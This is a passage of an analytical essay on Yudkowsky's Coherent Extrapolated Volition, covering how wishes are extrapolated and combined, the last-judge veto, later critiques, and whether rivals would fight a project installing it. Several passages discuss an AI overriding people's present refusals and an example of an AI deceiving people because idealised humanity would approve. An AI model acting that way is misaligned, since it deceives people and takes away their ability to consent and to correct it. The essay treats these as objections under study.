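Yudkowsky describes the ideal as upgrading a real mind by adding the new knowledge, letting the person think for a year, and seeing what he believes after fifty years of growing up. The AI would only approximate this, and it might predict the views of a population more accurately than those of any one member. For example, it might assign a 99 per cent probability to between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated people agreeing on something, without being able to predict which ones.

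The boxes make extrapolation look easier than it is. Yudkowsky next supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, he might answer differently depending on how those years went, and today's Fred might not recognise the man who gave the answer. Yudkowsky therefore defines three quantities, which he admits are makeshift:

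- *Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about the banana has spread.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. You would not want the banana if you got it, but you would complain indignantly if you didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance you would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight. At long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

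Yudkowsky advises people who help their friends to stay at short distance, because people extrapolate one another badly and have evolved to enjoy meddling. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his refusal is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks different precautions suit an AI, and he lets it go further than a friend may. On Mill's view, though, Fred's refusal would still be final, however accurate the extrapolation was.

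### How the wishes combine

*Coherent* here means that the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. In a remark reproduced on the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky explained that the word does not imply that people will agree. Where they don't, the AI should keep acceptable options open instead of deciding for them.

Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how this could happen. Suppose each person's wish counts for its strength, from 0 to 10, multiplied by its clarity, from 0 to 1. Sixty people whose wishes have a strength of 1 and a clarity of 0.5 contribute 30 points. Ten opponents whose wishes have a strength of 5 and a clarity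 of 1 contribute 50, so they prevail.

The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards something specific. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The AI should therefore give more weight to a distant self's warnings than to its requests.

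Suppose a world has 100 people, of whom 50 are farmers, 40 are sailors and 10 are monks. One proposal would forbid copying anyone's mind without permission. The other would link all minds so that everybody feels what everybody else feels. Out of a possible 1,000 points, suppose a prohibition needs 100 and a positive change needs 400. Each entry below is the number of people times strength times clarity.

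| | Forbid copying minds without permission | Link all minds |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | For: 50 × 2 × 1 = +100 | For: 50 × 4 × 1 = +200 |
| Sailors | Against: 40 × 2 × 0.5 = −40 | For: 40 × 3 × 0.5 = +60 |
| Monks | For: 10 × 8 × 1 = +80 | Against: 10 × 10 × 1 = −100 |
| Total | +140 | +160 |
| Points needed | 100 | 400 |
| Result | The AI forbids it | The AI leaves minds separate |

The proposal to link minds fails even though ninety people in a hundred favour it, and the monks keep their minds separate. The prohibition passes with the support of only sixty.

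The sailors lose and can't opt out of the ban, and they still object after the AI has corrected their mistakes and let them think for longer. Premise 2 therefore still holds after extrapolation. Some actual farmers may object as well. The AI still counts all of them in favour, because the points reflect the wishes of the people they would become.

If spread and muddle are too great for the AI to find an answer, it must leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess. Yudkowsky adds that if people's extrapolated volitions include not wanting those volitions put into effect, the system replaces itself with something they do want, or shuts down.

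The unnamed commenter of 2008 was therefore partly right to think that the AI would destroy itself if too many people objected too strongly. But street protests would not be enough to make it do so, because although a person's present decision carries some weight in his extrapolated volition, the regret he would predictably feel later can outweigh it.

Yudkowsky expects people to agree on some important things because he thinks many quarrels rest on factual mistakes or on impulses that people would rather not have. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. Hatreds cancel best when they are evenly matched. In Bernard Williams's example, a large majority would like to remove a small minority. The minority could not cancel the majority's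 hostility by returning it, so it would have to rely on the strength of its wish to stay, or on the majority outgrowing its prejudice.

### A first procedure and a place to live

The programmers have to start the AI with some procedure for finding out what people want, which Yudkowsky calls the *initial dynamic*. The AI uses it to work out what code humanity would like to run, and the answer might be a legislature, a constitution or something that doesn't extrapolate anybody. The programmers then don't have to get everything right, provided that their first procedure is good enough to identify its replacement.

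He distinguishes this from CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement for the world. For that arrangement, he would like the kind of background rules he later described to Hanson, few enough for people to learn. But he would not program these rules into the initial dynamic, because they are his guesses, they matter only if humanity wants such an arrangement, and they might be hard to remove later.

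Yudkowsky mixed up the two purposes when he first wrote the essay. Within two days he decided that the rules on coherence and influence, including the higher bar for steering than for preventing, belonged mainly to the Nice Place to Live. In the initial dynamic, they could make it too hard to move away from the programmers' first solution. If every change needs a compromise, people can hardly ever agree to remove that requirement. A strong enough win might therefore have to be enough to rewrite the whole procedure. He left the original passage in to show that he was still working on the problem.

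The monks are therefore no longer guaranteed the high bar that protected them. If the farmers and sailors agreed strongly enough, they might replace the procedure with one that had no such bar. Yudkowsky accepted this. He wrote that if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity formed one bloc and 20 per cent another, the majority might vote to disenfranchise the minority, or to make sure that its members grew up selfish too. He called this "a real possibility" but would not add a bill of rights to prevent it, because he thought that programmers who did so would be taking over the world themselves.

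Yudkowsky called his essay on CEV obsolete because it confused the two purposes, and he allowed that he might scrap the idea the following year. But he kept CEV as the initial dynamic and was still defending that plan against Hanson in 2008. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* therefore goes too far in saying that he considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after publishing it.

Yudkowsky would have the AI combine everybody's wishes, though giving each person his own wish might seem less of an imposition. He argues that a collective procedure can replace itself with an individual one, but an individual procedure cannot change how people's separate wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made there would be permanent. They would also have to decide at the outset who counts as an individual. He worries that because babies' minds at six months contain no wish to grow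 into adults, an AI that took those minds literally might turn them into very powerful infants. He concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a first procedure that allows coercion, but he isn't sure it is.

### Nothing to fight over

The motives Yudkowsky lists in the essay include not hijacking the destiny of humankind and not giving people alive today a reason to fight over the initial dynamic. He had thought about something like Hanson's objection well before Hanson raised it.

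On hijacking, Yudkowsky writes that the programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He considers a man called Dennis who thinks fairness means Dennis should own the world. Yudkowsky argues that if you were advising the programmers and could not mention your own name, you would tell them to ignore such claims.

People occasionally asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. He first answers that they would almost certainly fail technically and cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He then supposes that they are brilliant and cautious, keep all of al-Qaeda's morals, and are afraid of ruining the future of Islam by some mistake of their own. They might ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew writing a superintelligence, and then follow that advice themselves.

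1. They can't usefully tell him to obey the Qur'an, because he would refuse.
2. They need advice general enough to correct deep errors that the person following it can't see.
3. He is most likely to accept such advice if it is also what he would want them to do.
4. So they tell him not to trust his present self, but to extrapolate a self who knew more and had grown up farther.
5. They still fear that his errors run too deep, so they tell him to include the whole world. They would prefer to include only Muslims, but he would not agree to that.
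6. Muslims are a minority of the world, so they also tell him to extrapolate to medium distance, where they expect everyone to see the truth of Islam.

Yudkowsky, who takes the part of the American, would write much the same program as the terrorists, so neither side would gain by stopping the other.

This works because each side expects extrapolated humanity to prove it right. They can't both be correct, so their agreement resembles a bet whose result neither has seen. Yudkowsky seems to realise how much the agreement depends on their not knowing the result. He writes that he doesn't want the terrorists to discover that "we'll all end up as atheists", because he wants them to go on imagining the triumph of Islam and not be tempted to meddle. If they did lose, they would find out once the AI was running, when it was too late to fight. That helps against premise 5, but it helps less against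 premise 4. People who accept a bet and lose have little to complain about, but most of humanity would never have accepted this one.

The example also covers few real rivals. Yudkowsky excludes projects whose leaders only want to rule, and those whose leaders don't fear their own mistakes. In 2004 he was unsure whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, but he thought they could agree not to care as long as they didn't know. He was more definite in his post of 11 December 2008, where he claimed that AI projects that think at this level can cooperate, whereas "Libertarianism!" and "Social democracy!" cannot.

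Eastland lost 35 points by its own standards because its project came second. If Eastland and its competitor would both install CEV, the future should be about the same whoever finished first, and that loss would disappear. But a government like Northland's, which cares about its own share of power, would still want to win. Eastland would also have to believe that its competitor's machine really ran CEV, which is part of the question of when rivals attack.

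### The last judge

Yudkowsky suggests that once the AI has worked out what it would do, but before it acts, a *last judge* chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness could see the outcome and answer only 1 (go ahead) or 0 (stop). He wasn't sure this check would be necessary, and he expected a finished theory of Friendly AI to settle the matter.

He limits the judge to one bit because someone who could ask for changes would be steering the future. His rule for the programmers is similar: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They may stop the AI at any time before the final launch. If the first procedure failed, he would let them try a different one, but he allows only about three attempts in all, since people who try sixteen procedures are really looking for the result they like. Choosing among three options takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, so retrying would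 give the programmers at most that much influence over the future.

Even a broad-minded judge might reject a good future because it was strange. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists would be glad to find slavery gone, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. But without a judge to look at the outcome, nobody could catch a disaster. The judge is also the only protection Yudkowsky offers a minority that an extrapolated majority would mistreat. One person's veto is much less power than control of the world, but nobody outside the project would have had a say in choosing that person.

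### Later versions

Bostrom discussed CEV at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated it as a case of *indirect normativity*, in which the builders specify a process for finding the AI's values instead of choosing the values themselves. He repeated the argument about fighting, this time using a different pair, a member of the Afghan Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would be happy with a compromise such as letting girls attend school only up to the ninth grade. But both might accept CEV, because each believes that people would come round to his or her view if better informed and less biased.

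Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which Yudkowsky and others wrote for an online reference work on AI alignment, makes a similar comparison with physics. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on the experimental method, and more easily before the result is in. But an electron has a definite mass, while Arbital acknowledges that two people's extrapolated volitions might never converge.

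The biggest change in this version is that CEV is no longer the goal for the first superintelligence, because it is too complicated to get right at the first attempt. The first machine should probably carry out a limited task, such as a pivotal act, and the members of a project could agree in advance to use the second for CEV. Rivals would then face the pivotal act first, with all the objections to a machine that only prevents other superintelligences, and would have to trust the builders about what came next.

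Arbital also has a more elaborate answer to the danger of a selfish majority, for example if 90 per cent of extrapolated humanity would approve of keeping artificial people as slaves.

1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone alive.
2. It then works out the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. This second group may accept or reject the first result but not amend it.
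3. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone, but leaves out any part of a person's extrapolated thinking that would ignore other people if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote again. If they reject this result as well, the AI shuts down.

The contributors could veto a slaveholding future in this way, but nobody else could. Yudkowsky had said in 2004 that the programmers deserved no larger vote than other people. People in a country with no part in the project might reasonably ask why their horror at the result should count for less than the contributors' horror.

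A commenter on Arbital made the opposite complaint, that the contributors get too little. The commenter argued that the natural way to avoid conflict is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to break away. Equal weights would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to cause trouble. The commenter thought that growing wealth could satisfy people who just want happy, normal lives, but not those who care what happens in the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to CEV as a way of keeping the peace, but not to its fairness, since powerful people can be dangerous without deserving more influence.

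In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note on combining wishes to the same text. Bostrom had proposed a kind of parliament in which different views bargain with one another, and if the bargaining fails, a randomly chosen participant decides everything. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that this gives far too much power to anyone who wants to harm the rest. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the bargaining fails, the expected value for the others is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to hand over all the world's resources in return for being left unharmed. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point for bargaining. He wrote that anyone who might miss such a problem, perhaps including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He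 also thought that implementing it probably wasn't a good move for present-day humans, even if they had a long time to think.

Two more recent papers borrow from CEV without adopting it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) shares the concern that people's current wishes may be confused or self-destructive, but does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint for an AI to extrapolate. It aims instead at a messier world of many actors who pursue different goals. *Position* (2026) holds that no extrapolated wish should override certain requirements, including honesty and obedience to law. It gives the example of an AI that concludes idealised humanity would approve of some well-meant deception. Under CEV that AI would deceive people, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust its promises.

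Yudkowsky has since come to treat halting AI development as more urgent than choosing an AI's values. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call the question "Aligned to whom?" thorny but moot at present, because nobody can reliably get any particular goal into an AI. They want development to halt whatever the answer is. A worldwide halt would also be imposed on people who object to it, but human governments could enforce it, and later governments could lift it.

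## Whether a procedure that counts everyone still takes a side

CEV gives its programmers no more say than anyone else. In his remark about war, Hanson argued that wanting a fair procedure is still a preference, and that other people may want something else. He was replying to this plan, so he wasn't accusing Yudkowsky of forcing socialism or happiness on people.

### "Even very meta loves are loves"

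Hanson's point was that a man who lets a panel of judges choose the woman he loves still has a love of his own. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Somebody has to choose what the AI will aim at.
2. He can choose an outcome, such as wealth for everyone, or a procedure for choosing outcomes, or a procedure for choosing procedures.
3. Each step up leaves him less control over the result, but he still picks the step at which to stop and the procedure to install there.
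4. People who wanted a different procedure, or no AI at all, get his anyway, because the AI is too strong to resist.
5. Many of them will therefore see his attempt to build it as hostile.

Yudkowsky had accepted the third step four years earlier in his CEV essay, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." In 2008 he denied that this made it like any other attempt to get one's own way. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, he objected to the word "love" because it suggests wanting something directly, as people like cookies. He said he had no such direct liking for seeing everyone's considered views put into effect. He had moved from his own wants to everyone's because he was trying to be fair. He argued that someone who finds a pie and volunteers to cut it into three shares is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it, even though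 cutting it shows that the first person values fairness.

Yudkowsky is right about this, and his own example supports him. In the CEV essay, he considers that he might turn out to be one of the 5 per cent whose philosophies lead to pure libertarianism, in which case he would have thrown away his one chance to free humanity. He was willing to take that risk. Since he would accept losing under his own procedure, he is doing more than getting his way indirectly. This weakens premise 4, the claim that he wrongs the objectors much as an attacker would.

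But nobody owned the pie. Suppose instead that three hikers have each brought lunch, and one takes all the food at gunpoint and divides it equally. He divides it as fairly as the man with the pie did, but the other two still have a serious complaint. CEV would determine what happens both to things nobody owns, such as distant stars, and to things people already have, such as a say in how their own country is run.

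Yudkowsky also wrote that one might as well accuse Martin Luther King of declaring total war on the rest of the United States because he wanted a nonviolent resolution. This is a better example than the pie, because King's success involved coercion. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 required hotels and restaurants to serve black customers, and an Atlanta motel owner fought it up to the Supreme Court and lost. Hardly anyone would now say that the government had made war on him, so overruling people's objections isn't enough to make a wish hostile in the way premise 4 claims. But King had to persuade a legislature that voters could replace, whereas CEV's programmers would not have to persuade anyone.

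The civil rights movement also fits Hanson's prediction. In 1962 a mob at the University of Mississippi fought federal marshals to keep out one black student, and two people died. The rioters fought even though they had no good claim to what they were defending.

The commenter who brought up the Whiskey Rebellion against Yudkowsky's praise of George Washington also said that Washington had led a violent war of secession, and called the replacement of the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, unlawful. The Articles required every state to agree to any change, but the new Constitution took effect once nine of the thirteen had ratified it. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, then joined by a majority of two votes after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it. The other states had replaced the unanimity rule without the consent of a state that was relying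 on it.

These cases show that the founders of even a widely admired procedure may force it on people who reject it. They don't show that Washington was no better than a tyrant. The commenter was less convincing about King. Some people had accused King of implicitly threatening more riots, but warning that injustice leads to riots is not the same as threatening to start one.

Another commenter, Phil Goetz, preferred to let populations with different values compete, because he thought competition had been good at developing values. He expected that the programmers' philosophies would be harder to escape under CEV than under ordinary cultural change. But preferring competition also means preferring a procedure, and the losers may never have agreed to take part. If taking a side were enough to count as an act of war, defending the present arrangement would be one too. CEV differs in that its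 builders would install it all at once, with a power that nobody could later overcome.

### Three people and a pie

Yudkowsky's pie comes from *The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a dialogue he had published that July. Three strangers, Xannon, Yancy and Zaire, find a blueberry pie in a forest clearing and agree to divide it fairly. Yancy takes this to mean equal shares. Zaire says that because he is hungry, a fair division gives him half and the others a quarter each.

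Xannon also favours equal shares but hopes to settle the dispute fairly by averaging everyone's proposals with equal weight. Zaire complains that this counts Yancy's theory twice just because two people hold it. Zaire would get more if they averaged the two theories instead of the three people's proposals.

| Way of dividing the pie | Xannon and Yancy each get | Zaire gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% |
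| Zaire's theory | 25% | 50% |
| Average of the three people's proposals | 31% | 39% |
| Average of the two theories | 29% | 42% |

Yancy rejects both averages. Equal shares already take Zaire's wishes into account, so averaging counts them again and rewards him for being selfish. A reader made a similar point in the comments. Under Xannon's rule, Zaire could raise his share from 39 to 56 per cent by claiming that fairness entitled him to the whole pie. The others could protect themselves only by making equally greedy claims.

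Xannon thinks people arrive at fairness by agreeing. Yancy replies that "Fairness is not agreement, fairness is symmetry," and gives the example of a society that treats women like farm animals. It has never occurred to anyone there, including the women, that things could be different, and nobody has complained, but Yancy still thinks the society is unfair.

Symmetry alone doesn't settle the matter, though. Zaire's rule is also symmetrical if it means that the hungriest person always gets the largest share. One reader pointed out that nobody would give every person on Earth an equal portion of insulin. Another, Lewis Powell, asked what would be fair if all three had been poisoned and the only antidote was a whole blueberry pie, so that equal shares would kill everyone.

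Any rule precise enough to divide the pie gives somebody a reason to prefer a different one. If the three people sharing it look for a higher rule to choose between their rules, they can disagree about that too. If they insist on unanimity, Zaire can refuse every proposal except his own, and the others go hungry unless they give in. A reader called Zubon expected Zaire to take half the pie while the other two were still talking. So any definition of fairness overrules the people who reject it, though some of them have much better reasons to complain than others.

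### Dennis, and what his case rules out

Yudkowsky complains that people keep objecting to CEV on behalf of a hypothetical Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world, and never on their own behalf. He argues that if they proposed what they themselves wanted, they would face objections too. This is a fair reply to someone who demands a procedure that nobody could dislike, but it is less fair to someone who just wants to be left out. Like a patient refusing an operation, that person doesn't have to propose an alternative.

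Yudkowsky's test is to advise the programmers without mentioning your own name. Dennis fails it because his advice, "Dennis should own the world", is no use to him without his name. The test is useful because it doesn't depend on Dennis's agreement. Even if he insists that his plan is fair, everyone else has a reason to ignore him that would apply to them too.

Zaire's proposal passes the test because "whoever is hungriest gets more" contains no names. Yancy's passes too, so we can't use the test to choose between them. Dennis could also pass by describing himself without using his name, proposing that the world should belong to whoever was born in a certain hospital at 4.12 on a certain morning. To rule this out, we would have to ask whether he would still propose it if he didn't know who that person was, which is close to a test that the philosopher John Rawls made famous.

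### Actual people and their idealised selves

CEV would count an idealised version of everyone, but the people who might fight it are the actual people alive now. A general deciding whether to bomb a data centre acts on his present opinions, even if fifty more years of reflection would change them.

Yudkowsky tells human helpers to accept Fred's informed refusal, but he lets an AI go further because a sufficiently powerful helper can't just obey. In his example, a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred tells it to stop talking back and follow orders. If the genie then granted the wish and Fred died, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between that and shooting Fred.

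This is a good reason for the genie to refuse the wish. But refusing leaves Fred as he was, whereas CEV might change the world he lives in while he is still saying no.

Fred might not even hear the argument. Yudkowsky writes that CEV would have no moral authority and that nobody would have to change their opinions to match it. But he guesses that an AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for the answer. Even if this is a good reason, withholding the reasoning would deny Fred the explanation that a human helper would owe him.

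Ronald Dworkin wrote in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose he would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is worth much more. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle you to make him sell at that price on Wednesday. CEV is based on what people would want if they knew more than they do now, not less, so its answer should be a better guide to what is good for them, but they still haven't agreed to it.

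The best defence of idealised consent is that actual consent from everyone is impossible. Somebody will object to any plan, including a plan to do nothing, so a builder who waited for unanimity would be letting the objectors decide for everyone else. The builder could also stay close to what people want now, acting only on wishes they would readily accept once somebody had explained them.

Limiting extrapolation to a short distance would answer much of the moral complaint, but it would weaken the case that nobody has anything to fight over. Yudkowsky's imaginary al-Qaeda programmers accept CEV because they expect medium-distance extrapolation to convert everyone to Islam. At short distance, most of the world would still reject Islam, and the programmers would lose their reason to accept the procedure. The more CEV relies on changes in people that an explanation couldn't bring about today,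 the more easily each side can imagine that everyone will come to agree with it, and the further CEV moves from anything living people have agreed to.

### When idealised wishes do not converge

People might still disagree after learning and thinking as much as they could. Professional moral philosophers have had more practice than most people at thinking about ethics, and they still disagree. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third favoured each of the three main theories of ethics, which judge acts by their consequences, by duties, or by the character they express. This is weak evidence about minds with centuries to think, but it is some reason to doubt that more thinking would bring agreement.

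The order in which people hear arguments may also matter. In the comments on his dialogue, Yudkowsky asked what to do if different orders would convince us of different things. He suggested that the AI could consider many orders, combine the results, and act only where they strongly agreed. Paul Gowder replied that if no order was uniquely rational, people would have to settle the matter politically before the machine could start. Yudkowsky answered that the machine couldn't find the rational order until somebody had defined "rational" for it.

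CEV isn't guaranteed to converge. Where people disagree, Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open. He would also let it vary how far it extrapolates and try its calculations in one alternative order. If that still produced no coherent answer, he would have the attempt fail.

This makes CEV much less of an imposition, but the programmers still have to decide how much agreement is enough. If the AI needs 99 per cent agreement to end ageing, just over 1 per cent of extrapolated people could block this for everyone else. If it needs only 51 per cent, a slim majority could impose something dreadful on the rest. The AI can't use CEV to find the right threshold, because it needs one before it can combine people's wishes, including their wishes about thresholds. CEV might later change the threshold, but whoever sets the first one decides whose agreement can change it.

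Leaving options open also doesn't affect everyone equally. If extrapolated humanity can't agree about dictatorship, and the AI therefore leaves dictators alone, their prisoners will not think the AI has stayed neutral.

### Whom the programmers count

Arbital bases CEV on the people who exist when the AI starts. Animals, people not yet born and any AIs with experiences of their own would count only as far as those existing people cared about them.

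In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret argues that counting only humans is a mistake because a superintelligence could affect any being that can feel. He proposes a "sentientist" coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that directly includes the interests of all such beings, which he thinks would make astronomical suffering less likely.

Arbital's reply is that including animals from the start would lock in a judgement that people might later reject. If people's extrapolated wishes were to include animals, the AI would include them. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky likewise left the extrapolated majority to decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Arbital adds that extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as to rule over other suffering animals.

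This risk is real, because there are at least three chickens for every person alive. If each animal's extrapolated wishes counted as much as a person's, the chickens alone could outvote humanity. But the rest of the reply would also justify leaving out most people. The programmers could extrapolate only themselves and say that if they would come to want strangers included, their own wishes would include them. Strangers would rightly reject that, because their interests would depend on the programmers' goodwill. Leaving out animals makes their interests depend on people's goodwill in the same way, and animals can't protest.

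That difference matters if the aim is to avoid a fight, because a government can attack a project that leaves its citizens out, while chickens can't attack one that leaves them out. But being unable to fight back is no reason to count for less if the aim is to avoid wronging anyone. Moret's version has the same problem, since someone must decide which creatures can feel and how much weight each gets.

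AIs that could copy themselves would raise a different problem. A reader of *The Bedrock of Fairness* suggested that Zaire could split into two people, claim a quarter of the pie as each one's equal share, and then merge again with half of it. A person can't do this, but software might be able to. Counting each copy separately would reward copying, but counting them all as one individual may wrong them if they have begun to lead different lives.

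### Leverage for the spiteful

CEV's designers also have to decide how extrapolated people should bargain when they disagree. Cederborg objected that the parliamentary version gives too much power to anyone who wants to harm the rest. That power comes from a rule that each person's delegate must negotiate as if an option with 1 per cent of the votes had a 1 per cent chance of winning. The AI doesn't actually hold a lottery, but the assumption is meant to give a majority some reason to make concessions to a minority.

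*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes how a procedure that counts everyone could go wrong. A few fanatics think that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise, but they would settle for a high probability of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates fear the small chance of the worst punishment so much that they agree to vote for the lesser one.

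The worse the maximum punishment is, the worse the deal delegates will accept to avoid it. Suppose one delegate in a hundred is a fanatic, an ordinary person's ideal future scores +1, and the maximum punishment scores −10,000. Without a deal, the other delegates expect about −99, so they should accept any certain punishment that scores better than that, even though ninety-nine delegates in a hundred want no punishment. If the AI could devise a punishment ten times worse, they would accept about ten times as much suffering to avoid it.

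A ban on threats wouldn't prevent this. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes a rule against blackmail as desirable but not yet fully specified. Even a perfect rule wouldn't apply to Cederborg's fanatics, because they sincerely want the heretics to suffer and aren't bluffing to get a better deal. Cederborg argues that a successful parliamentary CEV could have been far worse than human extinction, and that its defenders missed the flaw for more than a decade.

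Dropping the imaginary lottery would remove the fanatics' leverage but leave minorities with no protection from a majority. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers AIs that must choose any option that would beat every other in a majority vote. If 51 per cent of people agreed about everything and thought it would be only "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible, such an AI would do it.

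In the 2023 post, Cederborg proposes giving each person control over wishes about them. The AI would ignore a wish about Steve unless it expressed concern for his well-being or he agreed to have it counted. The fanatics' wish to torture him fails both tests, so his delegate need not fear it. The proposal resembles Dworkin's, which leaves out external preferences, but Cederborg's would keep the kind ones.

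The rule would be a considerable improvement, but the programmers would have to interpret it. An inquisitor might sincerely want to hurt Steve to save his soul, and they would have to decide whether that counts as concern for his well-being. If Steve is violent, his neighbours' wish to lock him up is about him and he won't approve, so they might have to express it as a wish for their own safety, which the AI could count.

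Cederborg doesn't claim that everyone would accept his remedy. He imagines Bob, who hates all humans and wants as many as possible to suffer, and admits that Bob would see nothing wrong with the original design. The remedy protects Steve by refusing Bob what he wants, so it takes a side against Bob, though someone can acknowledge this and still think it is the right side.

### Principles for people who go on disagreeing

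Political philosophers have long looked for ways to live with disagreement that don't depend on people outgrowing it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs about the good life. A clever Dennis would have no reason to propose giving the world to someone born at 4.12, because he wouldn't know when he had been born. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls added that reasonable people who think freely will keep holding different religions and philosophies. He hoped they could still support the same political principles, each for their own reasons, and called this an *overlapping consensus*.

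Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral differences, rather than to discover the true morality and build it into machines. He discussed finding such principles through an overlapping consensus, possibly on human rights, through choice behind a veil of ignorance, or through voting.

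Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance in experiments published in 2023. Groups of four gathered wood in a computer game in which some players had fields with far more trees. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should maximise the group's total or help the worst-off player. Those who didn't yet know which field they would get were more likely to choose helping the worst-off, and they tended to stand by that choice after they found out. This suggests that people can accept a principle that goes against their interests if they chose it before they knew their position. But the participants had volunteered, and they had little to lose in the game.

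Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that developers must be able to justify an AI's conduct to everyone it affects, and that the right principles are those a fair process produces. Sydney Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AIs should approximate the agreements people would reach under suitable conditions, using shortcuts where working out the full agreement would take too long. Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people would eventually converge on one ethics. They would let communities adapt AI to their own norms and would divide authority among many centres, much as *Positive Alignment* (2026) does.

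These proposals avoid some of CEV's difficulties. They don't need Fred to become a different person or humanity to converge, and most of them concern AI systems in societies that already have courts, elections and rival companies. Someone who dislikes the principles behind one assistant can use another or campaign to change the law. Much of the proposals' advantage over CEV is that they don't make a wish for the whole world. If a builder gave the same principles to a superintelligence to enforce everywhere, the people who rejected them would have no alternative.

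Rawls knew that some people would reject even fair principles. He wrote in *Political Liberalism* that a free society has the practical task of containing, "like war and disease", doctrines that reject democratic freedoms. He wasn't proposing to attack the people who held them, but he took a side and thought he was justified. Hanson's objection therefore applies to Rawls as well, though fewer people would object and their complaints would be weaker. A man who wants to deny his neighbours a freedom he keeps for himself can hardly call equal freedom unfair to him, though he may still fight it.

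He might also have a government's support. When the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, 48 states voted for it, eight abstained and none voted against. That is about as close as anyone has come to a worldwide overlapping consensus. The abstainers included South Africa, which was introducing apartheid, and Saudi Arabia, which objected to the right to change one's religion. The Declaration was not legally binding, so a government could vote for it and then ignore the articles it disliked. The vote would probably have gone differently if a machine were going to enforce every article.

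Even a government that sincerely accepted every article might have voted against such a machine. Quezon wanted Filipinos to govern the Philippines even if Americans would have done it better, and he could want that while agreeing with Americans about rights. A government like his could refuse to let a foreign AI company's machine enforce a set of principles even if it agreed with the company on all of them.

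## When rivals would have reason to attack first

A government unwilling to live under somebody else's machine could protest, bargain, build its own machine or give in. According to premise 5, those who foresee the wish have reason to fight first, but fighting would harm them too and may fail. Political scientists have long studied when a government that weighs these risks would still fight, and much of their answer applies here.

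### Why a deal usually beats a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, begins with the puzzle of why two sides ever fight, since both would do better to agree beforehand on the division that war would produce and keep what the fighting would destroy. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives an example in which each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning everything and the war destroys a fifth of it. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side on average, so any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 0.4 is better for both.

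Fearon doesn't deny that some leaders are irrational, or that some start wars because other people will suffer the consequences. But he asks why even rational leaders would fail to reach such a deal, and he considers three reasons.

The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But it couldn't use this knowledge to get a better offer, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

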